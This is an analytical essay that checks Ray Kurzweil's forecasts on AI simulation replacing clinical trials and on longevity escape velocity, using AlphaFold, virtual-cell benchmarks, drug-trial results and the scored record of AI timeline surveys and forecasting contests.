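At the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2017, Kurzweil said that biotechnology's effect on patients was "a trickle today" and would be a flood over the next decade. He went much further in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when he wrote in *AI-powered bio-tech can help deploy a vaccine in record time* (Kurzweil, 2020) that by the end of the decade people would be able to model all of biology realistically and simulate treatments "without the need for human trials".

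His 2024 book is more cautious. In one extract, *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, Kurzweil (2024) expects simulators to produce "some key safety and efficacy data" in hours by the end of the 2020s. In another, *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible*, he says that by then medicine can "start the process" of supplementing and eventually replacing human trials. The trickle has not yet become a flood, which he now expects by the end of the 2020s. In four years he had kept the deadline but reduced the forecast from the end of human trials to the start of a process that would eventually replace them. He still made the larger claim, without a date, in a June 2024 article for The Economist, quoted by Econlib, where he wrote that simulation "will ultimately replace today's clinical trials".

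Kurzweil has also moved his date for longevity escape velocity, the point at which a year of medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy. In early 2018, he told his MIT audience that it was about a decade away and that he thought he had already reached it himself. The 2024 book gives a date of around 2030, and he says 2029 in StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?* By October 2025, the date was "roughly 2032", according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. Over almost eight years, the predicted wait therefore fell from about ten years to a little over six.

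The forecast is hard to grade as he states it, because it applies first to the most "diligent" people and nobody can observe their remaining life expectancy. Death rates offer a better test. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so it rises by about 9 percent a year (2^(1/8) = 1.09). To cancel out that increase, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 8 percent a year. In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate fell by about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

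Kurzweil's own figures show that gains in American life expectancy at birth have slowed, from ten years between 1880 and 1900 to two between 1980 and 2000. Sceptics argue, according to Ynetnews, that medicine could add years quickly when it was preventing early deaths, but that most deaths now come in old age, from chronic disease and ageing itself. Kurzweil agrees with the sceptics about the past but expects AI to change the trend.

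### How AlphaFold works

Kurzweil's best evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years.

CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, is a good test of such programs. The organisers hand out the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. They lay each prediction over the measured shape and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) The score is the average of the four percentages. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

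On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018. AlphaFold 2, a new design, raised it to 87 in 2020, and its median across all the proteins that year was 92.4.

AlphaFold 2 works in four steps:

1. A search program collects the sequences of related proteins from other species and lines them up. If two positions tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a bulkier amino acid at one leaves less room at the other.
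2. A network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines it 48 times. The entries have to fit together. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.
3. A second network turns the table into positions for the atoms.
4. The program feeds the result back to the start and repeats the process three times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the shape is.

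In training, the program compared its predicted positions with measured ones, and backpropagation corrected the weights.

### A success of data more than simulation

In *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, a third extract from his 2024 book, Kurzweil compares the 2018 program to AlphaGo Zero and says that it "dispensed with established human knowledge". This is wrong, because the program's network had learned from about 29,000 pieces of proteins that laboratories had measured, although it did not copy from a catalogue of known shapes as some of its rivals did. AlphaFold 2 trained on a public archive of about 170,000 structures that scientists had been filling since 1971. Kurzweil himself told Science Friday that people had worked out 170,000 structures before AlphaFold 2. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, those measurements cost about $17 billion, while AlphaGo Zero's games required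 only computing time.

He also writes that AlphaFold accurately predicted 25 of 43 proteins in 2018, against three for the runner-up. Those figures are the number of times each team had the best prediction. When DeepMind published the work in *Nature* in 2020, it reported 24 accurate shapes for AlphaFold and 14 for the next best method, which is still a clear win but a narrower one than his figures suggest.

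Both versions of AlphaFold predict a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. A simulation calculates the forces between atoms and moves the atoms in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second. In 2011 D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of twelve small proteins in this way, the largest of which had 80 amino acids.

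Generated examples helped train AlphaFold 2. DeepMind had an early version predict the shapes of about 350,000 more protein sequences, kept the predictions it was confident about, and trained the final version on a mixture of these and measured structures. This supports Kurzweil's view of synthetic data, but the early version first had to be trained on measured structures.

AlphaFold 2 also needed far fewer than a billion proteins. A chain of 300 amino acids contains 44,850 pairs, so the model's training set did include billions of distances between amino acids. But distances within one protein depend heavily on one another, so counting each as a separate example is a lenient way to make the motto fit.

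Kurzweil told Science Friday that AlphaFold 2's predicted shapes for 200 million proteins were "exactly correct". When DeepMind and its partners released those predictions in 2022, they rated about 35 percent as highly accurate and another 45 percent as good enough for many purposes. A correct shape is only a start for medicine, because it does not show how blocking the protein with a drug will affect a patient.

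### How researchers train and test a virtual cell

Kurzweil expects simulation to advance from proteins to cells, then to tissues, organs and the whole body. In 2012, a Stanford team led by Markus Covert built a true simulator of a cell, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has 525 genes. The team combined 28 smaller models to represent every known gene function, using more than 1,900 measured quantities from some 900 publications. A human cell has about 20,000 genes, and nobody has measured most of the quantities a similar model of it would need.

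Most recent "virtual cells" are therefore neural networks that learn from experiments. In a typical experiment, biologists use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down one gene in each of many cells. They then count the RNA molecules from every gene to measure its activity, and compare the results with those from unaltered cells. The network takes the cell's normal state and the name of the altered gene as input, and learns to predict the cell's response. Researchers then test it on genes that were not altered in the training data.

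In 2025, several comparisons found that deep networks predicted the effects of gene perturbations no better than very simple methods did. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep models, five of which had first been trained on data from large collections of cells. One test used leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 individual genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the results for all the individual genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

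The simple method added the two single-gene effects together on a logarithmic scale. If turning up gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and turning up gene B quadruples it, the method predicts that turning up both will multiply it by eight. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this method. Simple addition can't predict interactions between genes. A deep model ought to help there, but the seven models did no better on interactions than assuming that the cells had not changed at all.

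No deep model consistently beat the simplest method at predicting the response to altering a single gene that the models had not seen altered. That method always predicted the average response across all the genes altered in the training data. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, reached a similar result at the drug company Pfizer, and *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten data sets.

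The average does well because many changes put a cell under similar stress, so the responses have a lot in common. In *AmbiModBench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model adds to that shared response. Their best method got the direction of the strongest changes right 2.3 percentage points more often than the average did in one line of retinal cells, but added nothing in a leukaemia line. They also found that some popular measures of accuracy stay the same if the predictions are shuffled among the genes, so a model can score well on them by predicting changes of the right size in the wrong genes.

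Not everyone accepts that deep models have failed. *VCBench* (2026) notes that deep learning can show advantages on measures designed to pick out the response to a particular change, and *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out". Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, all from laboratory cell lines. Their most useful finding was that training beforehand on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only a little, while doing so on altered cells of another type helped consistently, even with a simple linear model.

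### Virtual cells since the comparisons

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest for virtual cells. More than 1,200 teams submitted results in the first year, but the *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not yet consistently outperform simple baselines. The company Turbine came near the top with a regression model. Its *How did we get a regression model to the top* reports that predictions of some effects came close to the reproducibility of laboratory experiments when the training data were relevant.

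The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of altering genes in cell types for which they had only measurements of the normal state. The sequencing company Illumina won from a field of about 1,500 competitors. It credited a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a collection of experiments on more than 200 cell lines. According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all relied on real experiments.

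In December 2026, Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* reported clearer progress. The model trained on 564 million cell states and predicts only how a cell's response differs from the average one, so predicting the shared stress response doesn't improve its score. It was the only model in the study to beat the average on all 32 of the company's tests.

Some cancer cells escape engineered immune cells because they carry too little of the protein that the immune cells recognise. Google DeepMind used CellGemma to screen about 15,000 drugs and nearly 20,000 genes for ways to raise the level of one such protein. Several of the suggested drugs worked on thyroid cancer cells in the laboratory, and the immune cells could then destroy those cells. The announcement does not give the number of suggestions that failed, and cancer cells in a dish are much simpler than a patient. But the model made a useful prediction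 that a laboratory could check within weeks, which is good evidence that virtual cells can help choose experiments.

Biology now has a data set with Kurzweil's billion examples, but a billion is small compared with the number of possible experiments. Turning down each of 20,000 genes in 200 cell lines makes 4 million combinations, so a billion cells would allow about 250 cells per combination. Each cell line also has about 200 million possible pairs of genes, before counting drugs, doses and timing. The company Cellular Intelligence reports that many current methods catch fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules, and that measuring more cells may not make up for this.

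In cell biology, the simulator has to learn from examples, so it faces the same shortage of examples that Kurzweil wanted simulators to solve. Funders seem to agree. In October 2026, Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced $1.8 billion, largely to produce and organise measurements for such models. GenBio AI also released a system in 2026 that simulates two types of human cell from DNA upwards, but its co-founder David Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, said they had not solved cell biology, "at least not yet".

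### Kurzweil's own examples

Kurzweil likes to cite a flu vaccine from Flinders University in Australia. He says that in 2019 researchers used a "biology simulator" to generate trillions of chemicals and a second simulator to find which would strengthen the vaccine. The Flinders team instead described training a program on compounds known to stimulate the immune system and others known not to, then having it sort through candidates from a program that generated chemical structures. The sorting program was a classifier that had learned from laboratory results rather than a simulator. The vaccine entered an American trial in 2019 but does not appear to have reached the market.

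For his second example, he writes that an MIT team used AI in 2020 to develop a powerful antibiotic by analysing 107 million molecules, which gave 23 candidates, two of them especially good. He conflates two searches. The team found the antibiotic, halicin, in a library of about 6,000 compounds, most of which companies had already developed as possible drugs. It cured infected mice. The team then searched the 107 million molecules and tested 23, of which eight killed or slowed bacteria. The network had trained on just 2,335 molecules that the team had tested on the bacterium *E. coli*, so its success counts against the need for a billion examples. Halicin does not appear to have entered human trials.

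Kurzweil gives the Covid-19 vaccines as the most important case. Moderna had its vaccine's sequence two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and gave the first volunteer a dose on 16 March. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the genome was published. Human trials took up 277 of those days, or 81 percent, while designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two. Kurzweil could fairly answer that the length of the trials is why he wants to simulate them.

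### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tries to confirm this in hundreds or thousands of patients. Computers have contributed to the drugs now in trials in quite different ways:

| Drug | Condition | What computers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Chose which molecules to make | Dropped after phase 1 |
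| BEN-2293 | Eczema | Found the protein to attack | Failed in phase 2, 2023 |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for an old compound | Dropped in 2025 after longer follow-up |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Found the protein and designed the molecule | Encouraging in phase 2, 2025 |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Simulated how tightly molecules bind | Succeeded in two phase 3 trials, 2025 |

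Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the fullest test of AI drug design. Insilico randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the 17 on the placebo. The difference of about 119 millilitres would matter to patients if it were real. But the published margins of error imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about −10 to +250 millilitres, so the result justifies little beyond a larger trial.

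Zasocitinib is better evidence for Kurzweil, because its developers did use a simulator. The software company Schrödinger calculated the forces between candidate molecules and the target protein, which let chemists make only the most promising molecules. Binding is a narrow problem with known physics, but the simulator could not predict whether blocking this protein would help people with psoriasis. Genetic studies had suggested it would, and the trials confirmed it.

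Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group counted how drugs discovered with AI had done up to the end of 2023. The trade group BIO gives comparable figures for all drugs between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | All drugs that passed | AI-discovered drugs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Phase 3 | 58% | Too few to say |
| Regulator's review | 91% | Too few to say |
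| All stages | 7.9% | Not known |

(Kurzweil uses an MIT study's figure of 13.8 percent for all stages, which comes from a different way of tracking drugs.)

The phase 1 result is impressive and suggests that AI helps to design molecules that people can tolerate. In phase 2, ten drugs with the ordinary 29 percent chance of success would produce four or more successes about one time in three, so there is no good evidence yet that AI-discovered drugs do better. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 88 percent and changed nothing else, the share of drugs that pass every stage would rise from 7.9 to about 13 percent. That would be worth billions of dollars, but seven in eight drugs would still fail, mostly because they don't help patients enough.

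### What regulators accept

Regulators already accept simulation for particular questions. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let researchers test control programs for artificial pancreases on 300 simulated people with type 1 diabetes instead of on animals. When it approved the leukaemia drug ibrutinib in 2013, it accepted simulations instead of separate trials as the basis for several dosing instructions for patients taking other medicines. In both cases the developers understood the main processes well and had human data to check the model against.

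A 2022 US law ended the requirement for animal tests before human trials and named computer models among the alternatives. In April 2025, the FDA published a plan to make animal safety studies "the exception rather than the norm" within three to five years. The plan starts with antibody drugs, for which animal tests are often poor guides, and relies on computer models of toxicity and on human cells and miniature organs grown in the laboratory. That December, the agency proposed dropping or shortening six-month monkey studies for many antibodies. The change is large but limited to the tests that come before human trials, and if anything it makes the first human trial more important.

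Regulators let researchers use simulation to reduce the number of volunteers in human trials, but not to replace them entirely. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method in which a model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would do on a placebo. Statisticians then subtract the part of the outcome that the model could predict. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many people, so with r = 0.5 it can be 25 percent smaller. Researchers still measure the drug's benefit by comparing real patients, so the only drawback of a poor model is that the trial can't be made much smaller.

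American law still requires "substantial evidence" that a new drug works, including evidence from clinical investigations. An Econlib post argues that Kurzweil overlooks the FDA's power and that simulation will transform medicine only if the agency backs off. Kurzweil does mention "bureaucratic resistance" in his book, but expects the technology to overcome it. A doctor commenting on the post wrote that without the later phases of clinical trials, he would not know what dose to give, whether the drug worked or how it compared with others, so he would have no reason to prescribe it.

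### Could simulated trials replace real ones?

Kurzweil argues that human trials are slow, expensive and too small. Even a phase 3 trial may not include anyone who matches a given patient in genes, habits, other illnesses and other medicines. A simulated trial could include every combination. It could also get a good drug to patients years earlier, which would save lives. He accepts that a simulation might wrongly pass a dangerous drug, and sees the transition as a trade-off between that risk and these benefits.

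In 2021 Alejandro Frangi's group at Leeds ran the kind of simulation Kurzweil has in mind, a simulated trial of a mesh tube that diverts blood away from a bulge in a brain artery. They used 82 artery shapes and predicted that the treatment would work in 83 percent of cases. Three real trials had found between 75 and 87 percent. The group could also simulate high blood pressure and awkward anatomy with little extra effort. But the tube works mainly by changing the flow of blood, and the equations of fluid flow can be written on one line. Problems of this sort are near the top of Kurzweil's ranking, even though this one belongs to medicine.

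Most drugs act through processes nobody fully understands. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 percent. A simulator built on the medical knowledge of the time would very probably have predicted fewer heart attacks. But in a trial of 15,067 people, 93 of those who took torcetrapib died, compared with 59 of the others, and Pfizer abandoned the drug. It also raised blood pressure and the hormone aldosterone, through a mechanism unrelated to cholesterol.

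In principle, a sufficiently detailed model could have found the unwanted effect without anyone knowing about it beforehand. It would have had to calculate how the molecule affects every protein in the body, then follow the consequences through the adrenal glands, blood vessels and heart over more than a year. Current models have trouble predicting even a single cell's response.

Simulating more patients does not help if the model is wrong, for much the same reason that a driving simulator's errors carry over to the road. Suppose a drug's effect on blood pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the simulator is wrong by 2 points on average. With n patients, the typical error in the estimated average effect is

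√(2² + 10²/n)

With a million simulated patients, the error is still 2 points, whereas an unbiased trial of 100 real people would have a typical error of 1 point.

Medicine also lacks the right data. Each trial is arguably one example of whether a drug helps people, and the main American registry lists only around half a million studies of all kinds. Large cell experiments supply far more examples, but they don't show whether a drug helps people. AlphaFold managed with 170,000 structures, but its task was easier because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape, whereas a trial's result depends on the drug, the dose, the patients, their other treatments and what the investigators chose to measure.

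The slowest part may be checking the simulator. A program could simulate ten years of a patient's life in an hour, but finding out whether it was right about a new kind of drug would take ten years. The best available alternative is to test it on old trials, as Frangi's group did. This works less well for models trained on the medical literature, since their training data may include the results, and an untested type of drug may behave unlike any in the old trials. Mathematics moved so fast in 2026 partly because a computer can check a proof in minutes or hours. Faster AI research could suggest better treatments for ageing, but it would not shorten the wait to find out whether patients live longer.

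### What would have to happen by the end of 2029

Kurzweil's modest 2024 forecast had arguably come true before he made it, because the FDA received "some key safety data" about ibrutinib from simulators in 2013. A stricter and more useful forecast would be that a regulator will approve a new type of drug after accepting simulated patients in place of a whole phase of human trials. That could happen by the end of 2029, most likely for a rare disease with a well-understood cause.

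For the 2020 forecast to come true, simulators would have to predict the effects of drugs across medicine well enough to make human trials unnecessary. Approval without trials would not be enough, since a regulator could lower its standards. Developers could show progress by publishing predictions for fifty phase 2 trials before the results were known. Someone who always predicted failure would be right about 36 times, give or take three. A simulator that was right 43 times or more would probably have some predictive skill, and 48 correct predictions would be a serious argument for skipping some trials. With three years left and virtual cells only now reliably beating an average, the 2020 forecast will almost certainly fail.

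Escape velocity would not be due until 2032, but death rates should start to fall faster before then. If death rates at every age fell by 8 percent a year for three years, they would end up 22 percent lower, compared with about 3 percent lower at the 2000–2019 pace.

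## What surveys and scored forecasts show, 2012–2026

Kurzweil, Simon and Brooks each made enough forecasts to show a personal style, but it takes forecasts from many people to tell whether AI forecasters tend to err in the same direction. Some researchers have collected forecasts from old books and articles, and others have surveyed AI researchers. The best evidence comes from contests in which forecasters make numerical predictions that are later scored.

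### The database of 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had collected them from the literature. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance if there was one. If the forecaster described something slightly above or below human level, he left the date unchanged.

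Of the 95 dates, 34 fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. This range is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work sound important, but they can retire before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts chose this range about equally often, and that 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. They concluded that expertise did not help. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades to find out.

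Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict a technology will arrive near the end of their own lives. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and noticed that the dates fell around each colleague's seventieth birthday. Kurzweil's forecast might fit this pattern, since he will be 81 in 2029. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps had been spread evenly over thirty years on either side, about nine would have landed there by chance.

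AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a simpler test on a corrected version of the data. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a 70-year-old only ten or fifteen, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero, which seems to rule out the strict version of the law. A looser version, in which people expect AI before they die, is hard to test because almost any prediction by a young person fits it.

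### A misread column

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published database recorded how each person had arrived at a date, but not whether that person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had treated the 62 predictions whose method was listed as "expert authority" as the expert predictions, and the other 33 as the non-expert ones. As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks, Good and Moravec appeared in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the doubtful Minsky quotation, counted as an expert.

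Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace had found the error because the data were public. MIRI added a warning to the paper in 2017, but Armstrong and colleagues had already repeated the claim in 2014. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what people did for a living:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
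|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though some are so small that their percentages are rough. Researchers who work on human-level AI are the most optimistic, but their optimism is weak evidence that they know more, because people who thought human-level AI was a century away would have been unlikely to choose that career.

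AI Impacts, the research group where Grace worked, cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey results, repeats by the same person and entries that were not about human-level AI. It found that similar people who answered surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than those in the public statements. Selection bias probably explains the gap, because people who expect human-level AI in twenty years are more likely to publish a prediction than people who expect it in a hundred.

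The same selection affects the early record. Only six predictions in the corrected data date from before 1980, and all six predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of thirty years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. But the respondents in Michie's 1972 poll were less optimistic than those six, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*.

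### Asking the researchers

Questionnaires reduce this problem because they also reach people with nothing exciting to announce. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a later survey that also reviews earlier ones.

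The largest series began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They set a harder test. Machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. Each respondent gave three dates or three probabilities, and the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, and again in 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the three:

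| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 10% chance of machines beating people at every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of the same | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every job | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The researchers' estimate of when AI would have a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task moved by one year over six years. It then moved by thirteen years in fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. This larger shift cannot be explained by the survey's inclusion of researchers from more venues, because those from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

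The response rate was 15 percent, even though everyone in the main 2023 survey was offered $50, so the results may be biased. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that researchers with more than a thousand citations were only 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person contacted. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of the study, reports that most groups replied at similar rates.

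### How the wording moves the date

The last two rows of the table show a bigger problem. Jobs are made up of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too. Yet respondents put the date for all jobs about seventy years after the date for all tasks. The question about jobs came after questions about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about a real surgeon may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have pictured employers replacing people, although they were instructed to consider only what was feasible.

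Even the answer to the question about tasks depended on how it was asked. In 2023, half the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance at 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and their answers implied that it would reach 50 percent in 34 years. The researchers averaged the two methods because nobody knows which is more accurate. The difference between the two results is larger than the whole shift between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts.

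Forecasts also varied with where respondents had taken their first degree. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. By 2023, graduates of Asian universities expected this only 11 years earlier than everyone else.

It seems best to ignore the exact dates and look at how the answers change when the wording stays the same, because most respondents had probably never worked out a date before they opened the questionnaire. A separate survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh suggests that experts were more cautious than the public. His AI experts gave a median of 2061 and his roboticists 2065, while readers of an online article about a poker program gave 2039.

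### Checking the milestones

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, many of which have since come due. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with events up to 2023. The table gives some of his median dates, with later events added:

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
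| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

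In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics exam, on which the best student had scored 90. The theorem milestone has only arguably been met, because it requires the machine to think of the theorems as well as prove them, and people still chose most of the problems that AI solved in 2026.

AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when respondents answered in May and June 2016, so Grace's team asked when a computer would beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played. They put that number at about 50,000 for Lee. The combined forecast was 17.6 years, or about 2034, although people who simply named a 50 percent date said 2024 or 2025. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games, nearly a hundred times the limit, and nobody appears to have met the condition since. This milestone tests whether a machine can learn from few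 examples, which Kurzweil considered a more interesting goal than simulation.

By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late, about what you would expect from an unbiased group. The 2022 respondents did far worse, predicting nine too late and none too early. They expected the poker milestone in 2027, though a program had already beaten leading professionals in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

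The score of nine to nothing overstates how badly the forecasts did. The earliest date in the 2022 forecasts was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no milestone could yet have been late. The much stronger evidence against the forecasts is that respondents had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10 percent chance of happening by the time they did.

Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right, such as five for something hard but not very hard, and give the same number each time they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical predicted date for a milestone slipped by three years, halfway between the six expected if people always gave the same number and the zero expected if they kept to a fixed date.

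### The Brier score

Counting hits and misses doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was. The State of AI Report, which an investor publishes every year, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its own predictions. That record would be excellent if the predictions had seemed unlikely to come true, but poor if they had seemed almost certain.

The Brier score takes confidence into account. It is the squared difference between the probability p that someone gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

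(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. In 2016 respondents gave a 90 percent chance that a program would play poker at championship level within five and a half years. One did, so the forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Respondents gave at least a 50 percent chance of success at *Angry Birds* over the same period. No program succeeded, so treating that forecast as 50 percent gives a score of (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. The average of the two scores is 0.13.

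Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The formula also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but a worse score of 0.30 by answering 0 percent.

Levermore (2023) applied this to all 32 of the 2016 milestones and got 0.21. (Another version of his post, AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives 0.19.) He judged that respondents had expected about nine milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made their score worse. He concluded that they had done fairly well.

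The experts predicted the overall pace well, but there is little sign that they knew which milestones would come first. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, and gave each of the 32 the same 28 percent chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method rounded probabilities down, which slightly worsened the experts' score, so they probably had some skill at telling the milestones apart, but not much. Progress was faster than they expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

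### Two contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ten months later he compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school contest problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
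| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected models to reach about 50 percent on MATH in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly fast. On June 30, 2022, Google announced Minerva, which had already reached that level. Google had further trained an existing language model on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, then used the model's most common answer over many attempts. These were ordinary steps, but the forecasters had extrapolated from earlier models that nobody had prepared for mathematics. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than they expected, so they did not underestimate progress on every benchmark.

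The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) and 80 experts on AI and other subjects. They argued in teams before giving their final probabilities. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical superforecaster said 2035, and the typical expert said 2030.

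Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a follow-up that year, the institute reported that the superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 percent. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 percent. The experts' knowledge of AI helped, but their average was still only 24.6 percent. The same few advances in language models lay behind most of the four results, so the forecasts count as fewer than four independent failures.

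### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed a year and a half of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025.

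| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
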